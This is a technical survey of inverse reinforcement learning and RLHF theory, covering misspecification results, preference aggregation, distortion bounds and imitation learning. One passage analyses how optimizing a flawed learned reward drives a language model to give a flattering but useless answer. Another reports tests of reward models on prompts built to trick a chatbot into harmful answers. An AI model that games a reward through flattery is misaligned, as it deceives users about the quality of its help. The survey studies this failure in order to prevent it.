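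The observer can recover the whole ranking of policies only if the model of the person has no error other than a wrong noise level β. A wrong β makes all the inferred gaps too large or too small by the same factor, so the distance from the true reward is zero. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* had found that overestimating β was damaging. The two results are compatible because Skalse and Abate's theorem assumes that the observer knows the person's entire policy and that the person follows the Boltzmann formula exactly at some noise level. Under the maximum causal entropy model, too, a wrong noise parameter is the only error that still lets the observer recover the whole ranking.

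### A discount rate that is wrong by 0.01

The 2022 paper also showed that the standard models cannot guarantee even the right optimal policies if they use the wrong discount rate or transition probabilities. At the time, Skalse and Abate expected a small error to lead to a similar ranking, but their *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) proved that it need not.

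The example of the woman in the garden shows why. Under her earlier rewards, she gets 0 for each period she starts outside and 1 for each she starts indoors. She is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, and her discount rate is 0.91. Going in when she is outside, or staying in when she is indoors, is then worth 0.91 more than the alternative.

An observer assumes that her discount rate is 0.90. If he considers only rewards that depend on where she is, he infers that the house is worth 0.91/0.90, or about 1.011, which is almost right. But he could also add shaping at the rate he believes in, with a potential of 0 for the garden and 100 for the house:

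| Move | True reward | Simple inferred reward | Shaped inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the garden | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go into the house | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Stay in the house | 1 | 1.011 | −8.989 |
| Go out to the garden | 1 | 1.011 | −98.989 |

At a discount rate of 0.90, both inferred rewards predict her choices perfectly. Now suppose someone measures her discount rate properly, and a helper uses 0.91 to plan for her with the shaped reward. Going in and staying there seems to be worth

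90 − 8.989 × 0.91/0.09 ≈ −0.9

while staying in the garden is worth 0. The helper therefore keeps her in the garden. In fact the shaped reward now ranks all policies in exactly the wrong order, so its distance from her true reward is 1. Had the observer's error been only 0.001, a potential of 1,000 would have had the same effect.

Planning with the observer's 0.90 would have avoided the problem in this case, but Skalse and Abate prove that no planning rate is safe for all true rewards. Their theorem covers any human model that shaping leaves unchanged, including the optimal, Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models. Except in environments where actions make no difference, an observer using such a model cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5, however small the error in the discount rate. An observer who assumed the woman was indifferent to everything would also get a distance of 0.5.

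This seems to contradict Hong and colleagues, whose bound shrinks to zero as the assumed discount rate approaches the true one. Both can be right because Hong and colleagues assume that the data would single out one reward function if the model were correct, which excludes the shaped alternative. In the garden example, an observer who has to infer only the value of the house makes an error of 0.011, while one who allows any reward for any move has no guarantee. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, but the observer must then be sure that the true reward function has not been excluded. Allowing only rewards that depend on where a person is, for example, would exclude the true reward of someone who enjoys arriving home and gets bored indoors.

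### Wrong transition probabilities and new environments

The result for transition probabilities has the same form. Suppose the commuter misses her connection with probability 0.41 and the observer thinks it is 0.40. If he knows her other rewards, he infers an average reward of about 2.99 for changing trains, when the true average is 3. But he could get that average from rewards of about 63 for making the connection and −87 for missing it. At the true probability of 0.41, these rewards average only about 1.5, which is less than the 2 she gets from the direct train. A helper who used them would never let her change.

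The same example shows why an inferred reward may not transfer to a new environment even if the human model is perfect. An observer who was right that the probability was 0.40 could still have inferred rewards of 63 and −87, which would mislead him as soon as the trains became slightly less reliable. Skalse and Abate prove that, for the standard models, some of the reward functions that fit a person's behaviour in one environment are as far apart as possible when judged in another, however slightly the transition probabilities differ. They prove a matching result for discount rates. Observing her in both environments would help, because a reward of 63 or −87 would make her behaviour change far more than it does.

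People are often unsure of their discount rates and of how likely things are to go wrong, and observers are even less sure. Errors in these parameters therefore seem more dangerous than errors in the noise level, which has had more attention. Skalse and Abate leave open whether their result about discount rates has a counterpart for hyperbolic discounters such as Alice.

### What a worst-case result leaves open

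Under Skalse and Abate's definition, a human model is not robust if a single pair of reward functions violates the condition, even if almost every other pair satisfies it. The theorems therefore show what an observer cannot guarantee, but not how often the observer will be wrong. An algorithm that favours simple rewards would not choose the shaped column in the garden example, or assign a value of −87 to missing a train. To account for this, Skalse and Abate assume that the true reward belongs to a set of likely reward functions with probability 1 − δ, and that the algorithm picks from that set whenever it can. If the human model is robust within the set, the inferred reward will be close to the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. But somebody has to specify the set, and the person's behaviour cannot show whether it is the right one.

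They also prove that no continuous human model is robust to small changes in the observed policy, but this result depends even more on extreme cases. If a woman goes indoors on 50.1% of occasions and an observer mistakenly records 49.9%, he will infer that she prefers the garden, and his ranking of policies will be the reverse of hers. The distance is then 1, the maximum. But if β is 1, her options differ in value by only about 0.004, so she would hardly notice his mistake. The distance is still large because it measures losses relative to the most she could gain or lose, however small that is. The mistake would matter only if she cared a great deal about the choice but still chose almost at random.

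Skalse and Abate conclude that people should be cautious when using IRL to learn someone's preferences. They recommend examining inferred rewards before relying on them, combining behaviour with other sources of information, and planning in ways that allow for errors in the reward. Their results support this advice, because such errors may not show up in the observer's predictions.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) distinguishes behavioural misspecification, in which people do not choose as the model assumes, from statistical misspecification, in which the learner's functions are too simple to represent the policy or the values correctly. It bounds estimation and approximation errors within the maximum-entropy model. If people choose differently from that model, the method still converges on a well-defined reward function, but that function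 may not be theirs.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a guarantee for imperfect demonstrators, provided that some reward function close to the true one fully explains their behaviour. The inferred reward then transfers to new environments about as well as the demonstrator performs, apart from the usual error due to limited data. The guarantee does not cover demonstrators who never vary their choices, because the method relies on variation to identify the reward.

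The assumption that a nearby reward explains the behaviour is reasonable for a skilled person who makes small mistakes. But Skalse and Abate's theorems show that behaviour that looks nearly optimal is not enough to justify it.

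## 2017–2026: Learning from comparisons when no single reward fits them

An observer who watches the commuter has to guess which routes she knew about. If he describes two routes and asks which she prefers, he knows exactly what she was choosing between. Companies collect such choices to train language models. People read two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and a program fits a reward function to their picks. A second program adjusts the language model so that its answers earn more reward. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues helped make it popular. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

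RLHF is a form of revealed-preference learning in which the observer asks for the choices instead of waiting for them. It usually relies on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(a person picks a over b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

where r is the reward and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). This is the Boltzmann formula for a choice between two options. Economists know it as the binary logit model, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes. If one answer is better by 1, people pick it 73% of the time, and if it is better by 3, they pick it 95% of the time. Only differences in reward matter.

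The formula assumes that everyone who compares answers has the same reward function and departs from it only through random mistakes. But people want different things, and they also get tired, skim long answers and interpret instructions differently.

### The closest model and the pairs people compare

*The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* asks whether RLHF would produce a good reward function if we ran it forever. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible reward function, the fit converges to the Bradley–Terry model with the smallest average KL divergence between its probabilities and the true ones. The average weights each pair of answers by how often people compare it. If the true probabilities follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the fit recovers them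 for every pair that people compare.

The true preference probabilities often cannot fit the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the log odds that answer A beats answer B equal the difference in their rewards, r(A) − r(B). The simplest example in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) has three answers, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in two comparisons out of three. Three people with consistent preferences can produce this pattern if they rank the answers ABC, BCA and CAB. The formula requires the three log odds around the cycle to add up to zero, but in the data they add up to 3 log 2.

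If people compare every pair equally often, the best fit gives all three answers the same reward. If nearly all the comparisons are between A and B, the fit puts A about log 2 above B, to match those comparisons, and C halfway between them. If nearly all are between B and C, B comes first, followed by A and then C, although nobody's preferences have changed. Inattention can also distort the ranking. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives a case in which the fit ranks B above A, although people would judge A best if they deliberated.

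Dong and colleagues attribute part of the excess prediction error to a reward model's failure to distinguish answers that people distinguish, and the rest to conflicts that no single reward can fit. A more detailed representation of the answers reduces the first part but can expose more of the conflicts. In experiments on ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. This probably reflects the difficulty of fitting the models, because a model with a more detailed representation could in principle ignore the extra detail and do no worse.

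### Curry, pasta and toast

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's comparisons but is not an input to the reward model, such as who is making the comparison. They proved that if people compare every pair equally often, the fitted reward ranks the options by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an option wins a comparison. Voting theorists have long studied a rule of the same name.

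This result holds because raising an option's reward improves the fit as long as the option wins more often in the data than the model predicts. At the best fit, each option's predicted share of wins therefore equals its actual share. In a Bradley–Terry model, options with higher rewards always have higher predicted shares, so ranking options by reward must give the same order as ranking them by actual share of wins.

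Suppose an assistant suggests dinners, and its users always pick the dish they like better:

| | Curry | Pasta | Toast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility to three users in five | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility to the other two | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Average utility | 7.2 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| Share of comparisons won | 60% | 70% | 20% |
| Fitted reward | 0 | 0.3 | −1.2 |

Most users prefer curry to pasta, and curry's average utility is almost twice as high. But pasta gets the highest reward because everyone prefers it to toast, while two in five users prefer toast to curry. Toast is nobody's favourite, but removing it would put curry first.

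The ranking also gives people a reason to lie. If the curry lovers claimed to prefer toast to pasta, pasta's share of wins would fall to 40% and curry would come first.

Fitting rewards differently would not solve the whole problem. If the first group's utility for curry were 3.5 instead of 10, every comparison would come out the same, but pasta would have the higher average utility, 3.8 against 3.3. No method that uses only these comparisons can rank the dishes correctly in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons alone cannot always identify average utility, even with unlimited data.

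The fitted ranking matches average utility when hidden context acts like independent noise that is equally variable for every option. That may be roughly true of raters' passing moods, but not when one group cares far more than another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off and would slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less often, and the students who need it lose a great deal. Average utility would give those students more weight, but it is also open to question, because it requires comparing one person's utility with another's and can let a few people with extreme preferences decide the outcome.

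Hidden context can also come from the instructions given to the people making the comparisons. One public data set combines comparisons by people told to choose the more helpful answer with comparisons by people told to choose the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 4% of these prompts, and a model trained on both kinds did so for 25%. They then fitted a range of scores to each answer, instead of a single score, and judged answers by the bottom of the range. This reduced the rate to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

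### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how badly an alignment method can serve people on average. They assume that each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that she compares options by the Bradley–Terry formula, with her utilities multiplied by a precision β that all users share. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves with unlimited data. A distortion of 5 means that users could get as little as a fifth of the best achievable average utility.

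If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D(β) = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many options. This is about 1.1 for β = 1, 2.5 for β = 5 and 5 for β = 10.

The guarantee gets worse as people choose more accurately, because random mistakes carry information about how much people care. Suppose β is 5, and 2.5% of users value one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0. The remaining users value the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.01. A user in the small group cares a hundred times as much as one in the large group, but is only about twice as likely to pick the answer she prefers (99.3% against 51.2%). The special answer wins about half its comparisons, as do all the others. No method can identify it from these comparisons, although its average utility is about 2.5 times that of any other answer.

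RLHF can do worse than this minimum. Gölz and colleagues show that when nothing limits how far training can move the language model, the distortion of RLHF is at most D(β)². For large β, it is at least about β, which is twice the unavoidable amount. The dinner example, in which RLHF would always suggest pasta, shows one source of the loss.

In practice, training keeps the language model close to where it started, and under this constraint the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β. Suppose most people love answer C, like A a little and get nothing from B, while a tiny minority likes only B. Nearly all the comparisons involve C, which almost always beats both A and B. But because of the minority, B may lose to C slightly less often than A does, so B gets a higher reward than A. If the original model hardly ever produces C, and training cannot change that much, RLHF is effectively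 choosing between A and B, and it picks B, which is useless to almost everyone. This example requires the compared answers to be very unlike those the model produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared answers match the model's own.

An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback aims for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat on average in a head-to-head vote, without relying on a single reward. That policy would suggest curry in the dinner example and, in the cycle of three answers, give each answer a third of the time. Gölz and colleagues prove that the method's distortion never exceeds D(β), even when training must keep the model close to its starting point.

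All of these bounds are for policies that treat every user alike. An assistant that knows who likes curry can do better. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) describes a method that achieves the same bound simultaneously for every group in a list, even when the groups overlap. For groups whose members share a favourite, the guaranteed distortion improves towards 1. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person, the worst-served group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning.

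These results no longer require everybody to want the same thing, but they still require each person's choices to reflect her own utility, apart from random noise. If most commuters say they prefer the direct train without ever having looked at the timetable, a method with low distortion will recommend it.

### Accurate predictions and bad answers

A reward function can predict people's comparisons well and still lead to bad answers. This happens because training changes which answers the language model gives. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* lists a paper on this problem, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions: Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret*.

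Liu and colleagues give the usual training objective:

maximise E[r(y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y is an answer, r is the fitted reward, π is the new policy and π_ref is the original one. The number τ sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the original. The best policy under this objective is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/τ)

so training makes highly rewarded answers exponentially more common.

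Suppose the original model gives a flattering but useless answer, worth 0, once in a thousand times, and all its other answers are worth 1. The fitted reward scores the other answers correctly but gives the flattering one a 10. On the original model's answers, the average error is only 0.01, and only about one pair in 500 contains the answer that would reveal the mistake. With no penalty, training makes the model give the flattering answer every time. With a penalty weight of τ = 1 it does so 89% of the time, with τ = 2 about 8%, and with τ = 3 about 2%. Each flattering answer loses a value of 1, so the regret equals the fraction of answers that are flattering.

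We can write the average error after training as

Σ π_ref(y) · [π(y)/π_ref(y)] · |r(y) − r_true(y)|, with the sum over all answers

The ratio in the brackets is largest where the fitted reward is highest, including where it is too high by mistake. At τ = 1, the average error in the example rises from 0.01 to 8.9. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore evaluates a fitted reward by the true reward the resulting policy earns rather than by ordinary prediction error. The agnostic guarantee for shoppers does not apply here, because it covers only new purchases that resemble the old ones, and training changes the mix of answers.

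The formula also implies that the average error grows by at most a factor of C if training makes no answer more than C times as common as before. A larger τ keeps C small, but it also holds back good answers. At τ = 2, an equally rare answer that really was worth 10 would also appear only 8% of the time.

It also helps to have accurate rewards for the answers that training will make common. Developers can collect new comparisons of those answers, or give more weight to old comparisons that resemble the model's current answers and refit the reward as training proceeds. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that this reweighting significantly improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks. Reweighting works less well when the old data contain few relevant comparisons. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*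 (2026) notes that guarantees can be weak even if the original model gives every answer some probability, and that if the assumed form of the reward is wrong, some error may remain however many comparisons people make.

Low training error may not even mean that the reward ranks the training pairs correctly. Programs do not directly minimise the number of pairs they rank wrongly. They minimise a smoother quantity, such as the logarithmic loss

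log(1 + exp(−(r(preferred answer) − r(other answer))))

Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, consider pairs of answers to which every reward function in the learner's class gives nearly equal scores. Scoring both answers equally then gives almost the lowest possible loss but fails to rank the better answer first. They prove that for such classes a low loss cannot by itself guarantee few ranking errors. These errors can matter when answers look alike but differ in meaning, such as "take the tablets with alcohol" and "take the tablets without alcohol", though often the two answers are nearly synonymous and the errors hardly matter. Mohri and Zhong restore a guarantee by requiring the preferred answer to score higher by a margin, with a larger margin for pairs that differ more in meaning. The guarantee includes a term for the class's inability to produce such margins, so it is weak for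 the pairs that the class scores nearly equally.

### Whether preferences are the right target

Even a perfect summary of people's comparisons may not be a good guide to their values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, often only when someone asks. For example, a person choosing between two replies to a grieving friend, one kinder and one more honest, can pick one but may have no fixed rate for trading off honesty against kindness. The data contains only the choice, but the reward fitted to it puts both replies on a single scale.

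Preferences also change over time and depend on context, so it is unclear which of them a general-purpose assistant should satisfy. Expected utility theory does not help, because it does not distinguish acceptable preferences from unacceptable ones. Sen's objection to using one ordering to represent a person's interests, duties and choices applies here too. Comparisons pooled from many people may mix judgements about a particular norm, such as harmlessness, with judgements about which answer is better overall.

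*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes aligning AI systems with standards suited to their social roles. The people affected would negotiate these standards, which could differ between systems. A general-purpose assistant, for example, would aim to be a good assistant. Reward learning would still suit narrow tasks and situations where people are willing to weigh their values against each other.

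This proposal improves the question we put to people. "Is this what a good assistant would say?" is a clearer task than "Which do you prefer?", and it allows for the view that people should not get everything they want. But developers still have to find out what the standards require in particular cases. If they do so by asking people to compare answers, people will still disagree about what a good assistant would say, and a single reward fitted to their judgements will still rank answers by Borda count.

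One reason to keep reward functions is that they are precise. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* calls for quantitative safety guarantees based on explicit assumptions that others can check. Gölz and colleagues could prove a bound on lost utility only because they had defined utility and specified how people's choices depend on it. Nobody can yet prove a similar bound for the ideal of a good assistant.

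Other work keeps preferences but tries to record more of the reasons behind them. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) gives the example of Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. An observer might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, when she only wants to avoid the flu. A utility function can give both outcomes high numbers, but it cannot show that she values one for the sake of the other. An observer who knew why she wanted the vaccination could predict that she would not want it if she were already immune. De Font-Reaulx proposes that machines should infer values from other values as well as from behaviour, which would let them predict what people want in situations that have never arisen. He leaves open what a machine should do when someone's preference rests on a false belief.

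In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues replace the single reward with several, one for each value that matters in a situation. Their method uses comparisons and demonstrations to learn what each value means in practice and how much weight each agent gives it. This preserves disagreements between agents that an average would lose. They tested the method on simulated firefighters and on simulated drivers choosing routes through a road network based on Shanghai's. But each agent's choices still depend on a weighted sum of the values, so the method assumes that each agent trades them off at a fixed rate, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* questions whether people do.

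## 2018–2026: Guarantees for demonstrators who are not optimal

An apprentice may fail to give a person what she wants because it cannot do what she does, does not record what she cares about, or copies her mistakes. Since 2018, researchers have proved guarantees that allow for each of these problems, though rarely for all three at once.

### An apprentice that cannot act like the demonstrator

The simplest way to imitate someone is behavioural cloning, which treats each recorded situation as a separate example and learns to predict the demonstrator's action in it. Unlike a mistake in ordinary classification, a wrong action changes the situations that follow. Suppose a job takes 100 steps and brings a reward of 1 for each step done properly. The apprentice acts correctly with probability 0.999 in any situation the demonstrator has shown it, but its first mistake takes it into situations she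 never encountered, where it earns nothing more. On average it loses about 5 of the 100. If the job takes 200 steps, it loses about 19, nearly four times as much, because it has twice as many chances to go wrong and twice as much to lose.

More demonstrations would make the mistakes rarer if the apprentice could copy the demonstrator exactly. In *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) consider apprentices that cannot. A self-driving car may not recognise the hand gestures that a human driver responds to at a junction, and a robot's joints may not bend as a person's do. None of the policies available to the apprentice then matches the demonstrator's, however much data it has.

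With unlimited computing power, there is a guarantee of the agnostic kind. Let d_π be the occupancy measure of policy π, scaled so that it adds up to 1, and let d_E be the demonstrator's. An algorithm called STILE looks for the policy in a finite class Π whose occupancy measure is closest to hers. With N demonstrated steps, the value it loses compared with her is at most

(3/(1 − γ)) · min over π in Π of ‖d_π − d_E‖₁, plus an error that shrinks like √(log|Π|/N)

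The first term corresponds to η, the error of the best rule in the class, but this guarantee multiplies it by 3. If γ is 0.99 and some policy comes within 0.01 of her occupancy measure, this term is 3 out of a maximum total reward of 100. However, STILE requires knowledge of how the environment works, and it compares every pair of policies. A million policies make about 500 billion pairs, and a neural network can represent far more than a million policies.

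Other algorithms share this difficulty with STILE. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues cite a 2024 theorem by Jia and colleagues about tasks with H steps and two possible actions at each step. In the worst cases, any algorithm that finds a nearly optimal policy needs a number of queries proportional to the number of policies in the class, which can be as large as 2^H. This holds even if the algorithm can query how well the demonstrator would do after any action. An efficient guarantee therefore needs a further assumption.

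### Policies that are nearly complete

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues propose an assumption about how much the apprentice could improve in the situations the demonstrator visits. For example, the apprentice might be a car that always waits at junctions where a police officer is directing traffic. The officer waves it on half the time and holds it back the other half. Going when waved on would gain 0.2, and going when held back would lose 5. A driver who saw the gestures could gain 0.1 on average by going only when waved on. The car cannot read the gestures, and going every time would lose 2.4 on average, so its best option is to keep waiting. The completeness error is the difference between the largest improvement that any choice of actions could bring and the largest that the apprentice's own policies allow, which here is 0.1.

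The guarantee uses the largest such error, ε_Π, over all the apprentice's policies and over every reward function in a known class R. It can be small even if the apprentice can't copy the demonstrator, because a different action may work about as well as hers. With unlimited demonstrations and rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the apprentice falls short of her by at most

Hε_Π + H²ε + H√(log|R| / n)

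where ε is the error in each policy search and n is the number of rounds of training. More computation reduces the last two terms but not the first.

The first term comes from measuring, at each step the demonstrator takes, how much better her action is than letting the apprentice take over from there. These differences add up to the whole gap between their values. Her action cannot be better than the best one available, so if the apprentice has made every improvement its policies allow, the difference averages at most ε_Π per step.

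This loss grows in proportion to the length of the job rather than its square, which is how the method avoids compounding errors. The bound can still be weak, because the total reward is at most H and the first term is therefore informative only when ε_Π is well below 1. An ε_Π of 0.1 allows the apprentice to lose a tenth of the maximum total reward.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues call their condition "reward-agnostic policy completeness". It covers every reward function in R, since the apprentice does not know which one is right. The proof still assumes that the true reward function belongs to R, so the condition is not agnostic in the learning-theory sense. Under that assumption, if ε_Π is small, the apprentice performs nearly as well as the demonstrator, however good or bad the demonstrator is.

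The algorithm starts its practice runs from situations in the demonstrations so that it doesn't have to search the whole environment. This can waste effort when the apprentice is less capable than the demonstrator. If the demonstrator reaches a shop by walking along a narrow wall, a clumsy robot can practise from halfway along the wall, but it will never get that far from the start. It would do better to practise on the pavement. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore add starting points from other records, such as those of a less skilled robot of the same build. They prove that this helps when the extra records cover the situations that the apprentice's best policy would visit. In their simulations, robots that could not follow the demonstrator performed better when they practised from such records.

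### Features the learner does not see

An apprentice with perfect control can still go wrong if it does not record what matters to the demonstrator. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, studied a teacher whose reward is a weighted sum of features and a learner that sees only some of those features, or only certain combinations of them. The learner matches the teacher's totals for what it can see. Its "teaching risk" is

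ρ = the largest value of w · v, over all changes v of length at most 1 that the learner cannot see

where w lists the true weights, scaled to length 1. If the learner sees some features exactly and others not at all, ρ is the length of the hidden part of w.

Suppose our commuter's weights are 0.8 for arriving on time and 0.6 for travelling with a friend, and the observer records only arrival times. The teaching risk is then 0.6. A helper could match her punctuality perfectly but put her on a train without her friend, and each such journey would reduce her reward by 0.6.

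In general, if the totals that the learner can see match the teacher's to within ε, their true performances differ by less than

ε/σ + ρD

Here D is the greatest possible distance between the feature totals of two policies, and σ measures how much the learner's view shrinks the differences the learner can see. The learner is again guaranteed to perform about as well as the demonstrator, provided the teaching risk ρ is small. Abbeel and Ng had already bounded the loss from leaving out part of the reward. Haug and colleagues also use the teaching risk to decide what to show the learner next, by repeatedly adding the feature that reduces it most. But only a teacher who already knows the true weights can compute ρ, so an observer who is trying to infer them cannot use it.

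Their simplest example shows that the best demonstrator may not be the best teacher. Five cells in a row have rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the learner sees only whether it is in the middle cell. An optimal teacher walks to the right and then alternates between the last two cells, for an average of 0.75 per step. The learner cannot distinguish this from walking left and alternating between the first two cells, which averages −0.75. A teacher who alternates between the middle cell and the one to its right averages only 0.25, but the worst policy the learner could confuse with hers averages −0.25.

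Missing features can also make good choices look like mistakes. Haug and colleagues prove that if the teaching risk is above zero, an optimal teacher looks suboptimal under any reward function that the learner can express. They assume that the possible feature totals form a region with a smooth boundary, an idealisation because the region has corners in a finite decision problem. Still, when the commuter lets a faster train go, she may have made a mistake, or the observer may have left her friend out of the features.

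### Learning what counts as a good answer

Developers often train language models on example answers written by people, before or instead of asking people to compare answers. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which adjusts the model to make the example answers as probable as possible. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, point out that this trains the model to predict how the writers answer, when we usually need only an answer as good as theirs. A mathematics problem may have millions of correct solutions that differ in approach, wording and punctuation, and the model needs to produce only one of them.

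They contrast two assumptions. The first is that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a known, fairly small class. The second is that the true reward function, which determines how good each answer is, belongs to such a class, while the demonstrator may answer in any way. They show that the second assumption is strictly weaker when the demonstrator is optimal. By analogy, a marking scheme is usually much simpler than a description of how each student chooses among the correct solutions.

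Maximum likelihood works well under the first assumption but can fail under the second. Suppose one reward function accepts 101 answers to a question, another accepts 100, and only one answer is on both lists. The longer list is the right one, and the demonstrator always gives the shared answer. A learner that models the demonstrator as picking at random from the correct answers chooses the shorter list, because this makes the observed answer slightly more probable (1/100 against 1/101). It then picks at random from that list and is right only 1% of the time, however many demonstrations it is given.

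The alternative that Joshi and colleagues propose keeps a weight for every reward function in the class. Let us assume first that each answer is either right or wrong and that the demonstrator is always right. For each question, the learner does the following:

1. Give the answer that has the most total weight behind it.
2. Look at the demonstrator's answer, and remove every reward function that counts it as wrong.
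3. Double the weight of each remaining function that counts the learner's own answer as wrong.

If the learner starts with |R| functions of weight 1, it makes at most log₂|R| mistakes, even though nobody tells it whether its answers were right. For a class of a million functions, that is at most 19 mistakes. The learner's answer had at least as much weight behind it as the demonstrator's, so step 2 removes at least as much weight as step 3 adds, and the total never rises above |R|. The true reward function is never removed, and its weight doubles whenever the learner makes a mistake. After M mistakes its weight is 2 to the power M, which cannot exceed |R|.

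A gentler version of the algorithm allows for graded rewards and for demonstrators who make mistakes. If the demonstrator's average reward is at most Δ below the best possible, then after m demonstrations the learner falls short of her by at most an amount proportional to

√(Δ · log|R| / m) + log|R| / m

leaving out the term for the required confidence. With a million reward functions and 95% confidence, the full bound guarantees a shortfall of at most 0.01 after about 27,000 demonstrations if she is optimal. It takes about 32 million if the learner can assume nothing about how good she is. This resembles the difference between realizable and agnostic classification.

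The guarantee holds however the demonstrator chooses, so she need not be optimal, Boltzmann-rational or even consistent. But it ensures only that the learner does about as well as she does, so if she is right 60% of the time, the learner may be right only 60% of the time. It also requires the true reward function to be among those the learner considers. If none of them penalises rudeness, the learner may give rude answers. Computation is another obstacle, since a reward model with just 1,000 parameters of 32 bits each can represent up to 2 to the power 32,000 functions, far too many to store a weight for each.

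Joshi and colleagues also show that matching a demonstrator's reward can be easier than predicting her answers. If every answer to every question is correct, a learner needs no data to match her reward. But if there are infinitely many questions, no amount of data will reveal which answer she would choose for each new one.

### Teachers who share values apart from random differences

Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, ask what a learner can make of many teachers, each of whom chooses optimally by slightly wrong weights. Teacher i has the weights

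wᵢ = w⋆ + random noise

where w⋆ is the set of weights that they all share underneath. The motivation comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who compared morality to grammar. People may have the same moral rules in mind but apply them imperfectly, as fluent speakers make slips when they are tired or distracted.

The learner pools the records of all the teachers and matches their average feature totals, using either Abbeel and Ng's method or maximum entropy. It then performs about as well under the shared weights as someone who picks a teacher at random and follows her policy. With 10 features and γ = 0.9, the proof requires about 266,000 teachers, each observed for 44 steps, to guarantee with 95% confidence that the learner comes within 1 of this benchmark, on a scale where total reward can lie between about −32 and 32. Noothigattu and colleagues say such numbers are realistic in some applications,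 and mention an earlier system that learned from 1.3 million people's answers to ethical dilemmas.

The benchmark's quality depends on the noise. If each of the k weights varies independently with standard deviation s, the average loss from following a random teacher instead of the best policy for the shared weights is at most proportional to ks. Adding teachers does not reduce this loss, because averaging imperfect policies still gives an imperfect policy.

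In the worst case, no learner can cancel out the noise and recover the shared weights. For example, people might choose among three restaurants. The first is fairly good for both food and quiet, the second has better food but is a little noisy, and the third is very quiet but has slightly poor food. If the shared values give food and quiet equal weight, the first is the best. But people whose own weights favour food will choose the second, and those whose weights favour quiet will choose the third. With suitable numbers, a third of people choose each restaurant.

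Suppose the restaurants also differ in two more features, say price and distance, and the second restaurant is the balanced one on these. If the shared values concerned only price and distance, the second restaurant would be best, and people would still split into thirds. An observer who knew everyone's choices could not tell which restaurant to recommend. Noothigattu and colleagues use this construction to prove that no algorithm is guaranteed to do better than a randomly chosen teacher. They also found that, under strict assumptions, a learner can recover the best option in a single-state problem whenever the choices identify it.

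If the noise is small, a learner comes close to serving the values that the teachers share, provided their errors are independent. Pooling the records of thousands of commuters who have never looked at the timetable will not help, because they all err in the same direction.

### Declaring how badly each demonstrator chooses

Ng and Russell's feasible reward set contains every reward function under which the demonstrator is optimal. Imperfect demonstrators can make it smaller. If an optimal demonstrator chooses coffee over tea, tea might be slightly worse or much worse. If we also know that a second person with the same values always chooses tea and loses at most 0.1 in reward by doing so, then tea is at most 0.1 worse. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026), Riccardo Poiani and colleagues showed in 2024 that adding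 imperfect demonstrators shrinks the feasible set, but they assumed that an optimal demonstrator was also available.

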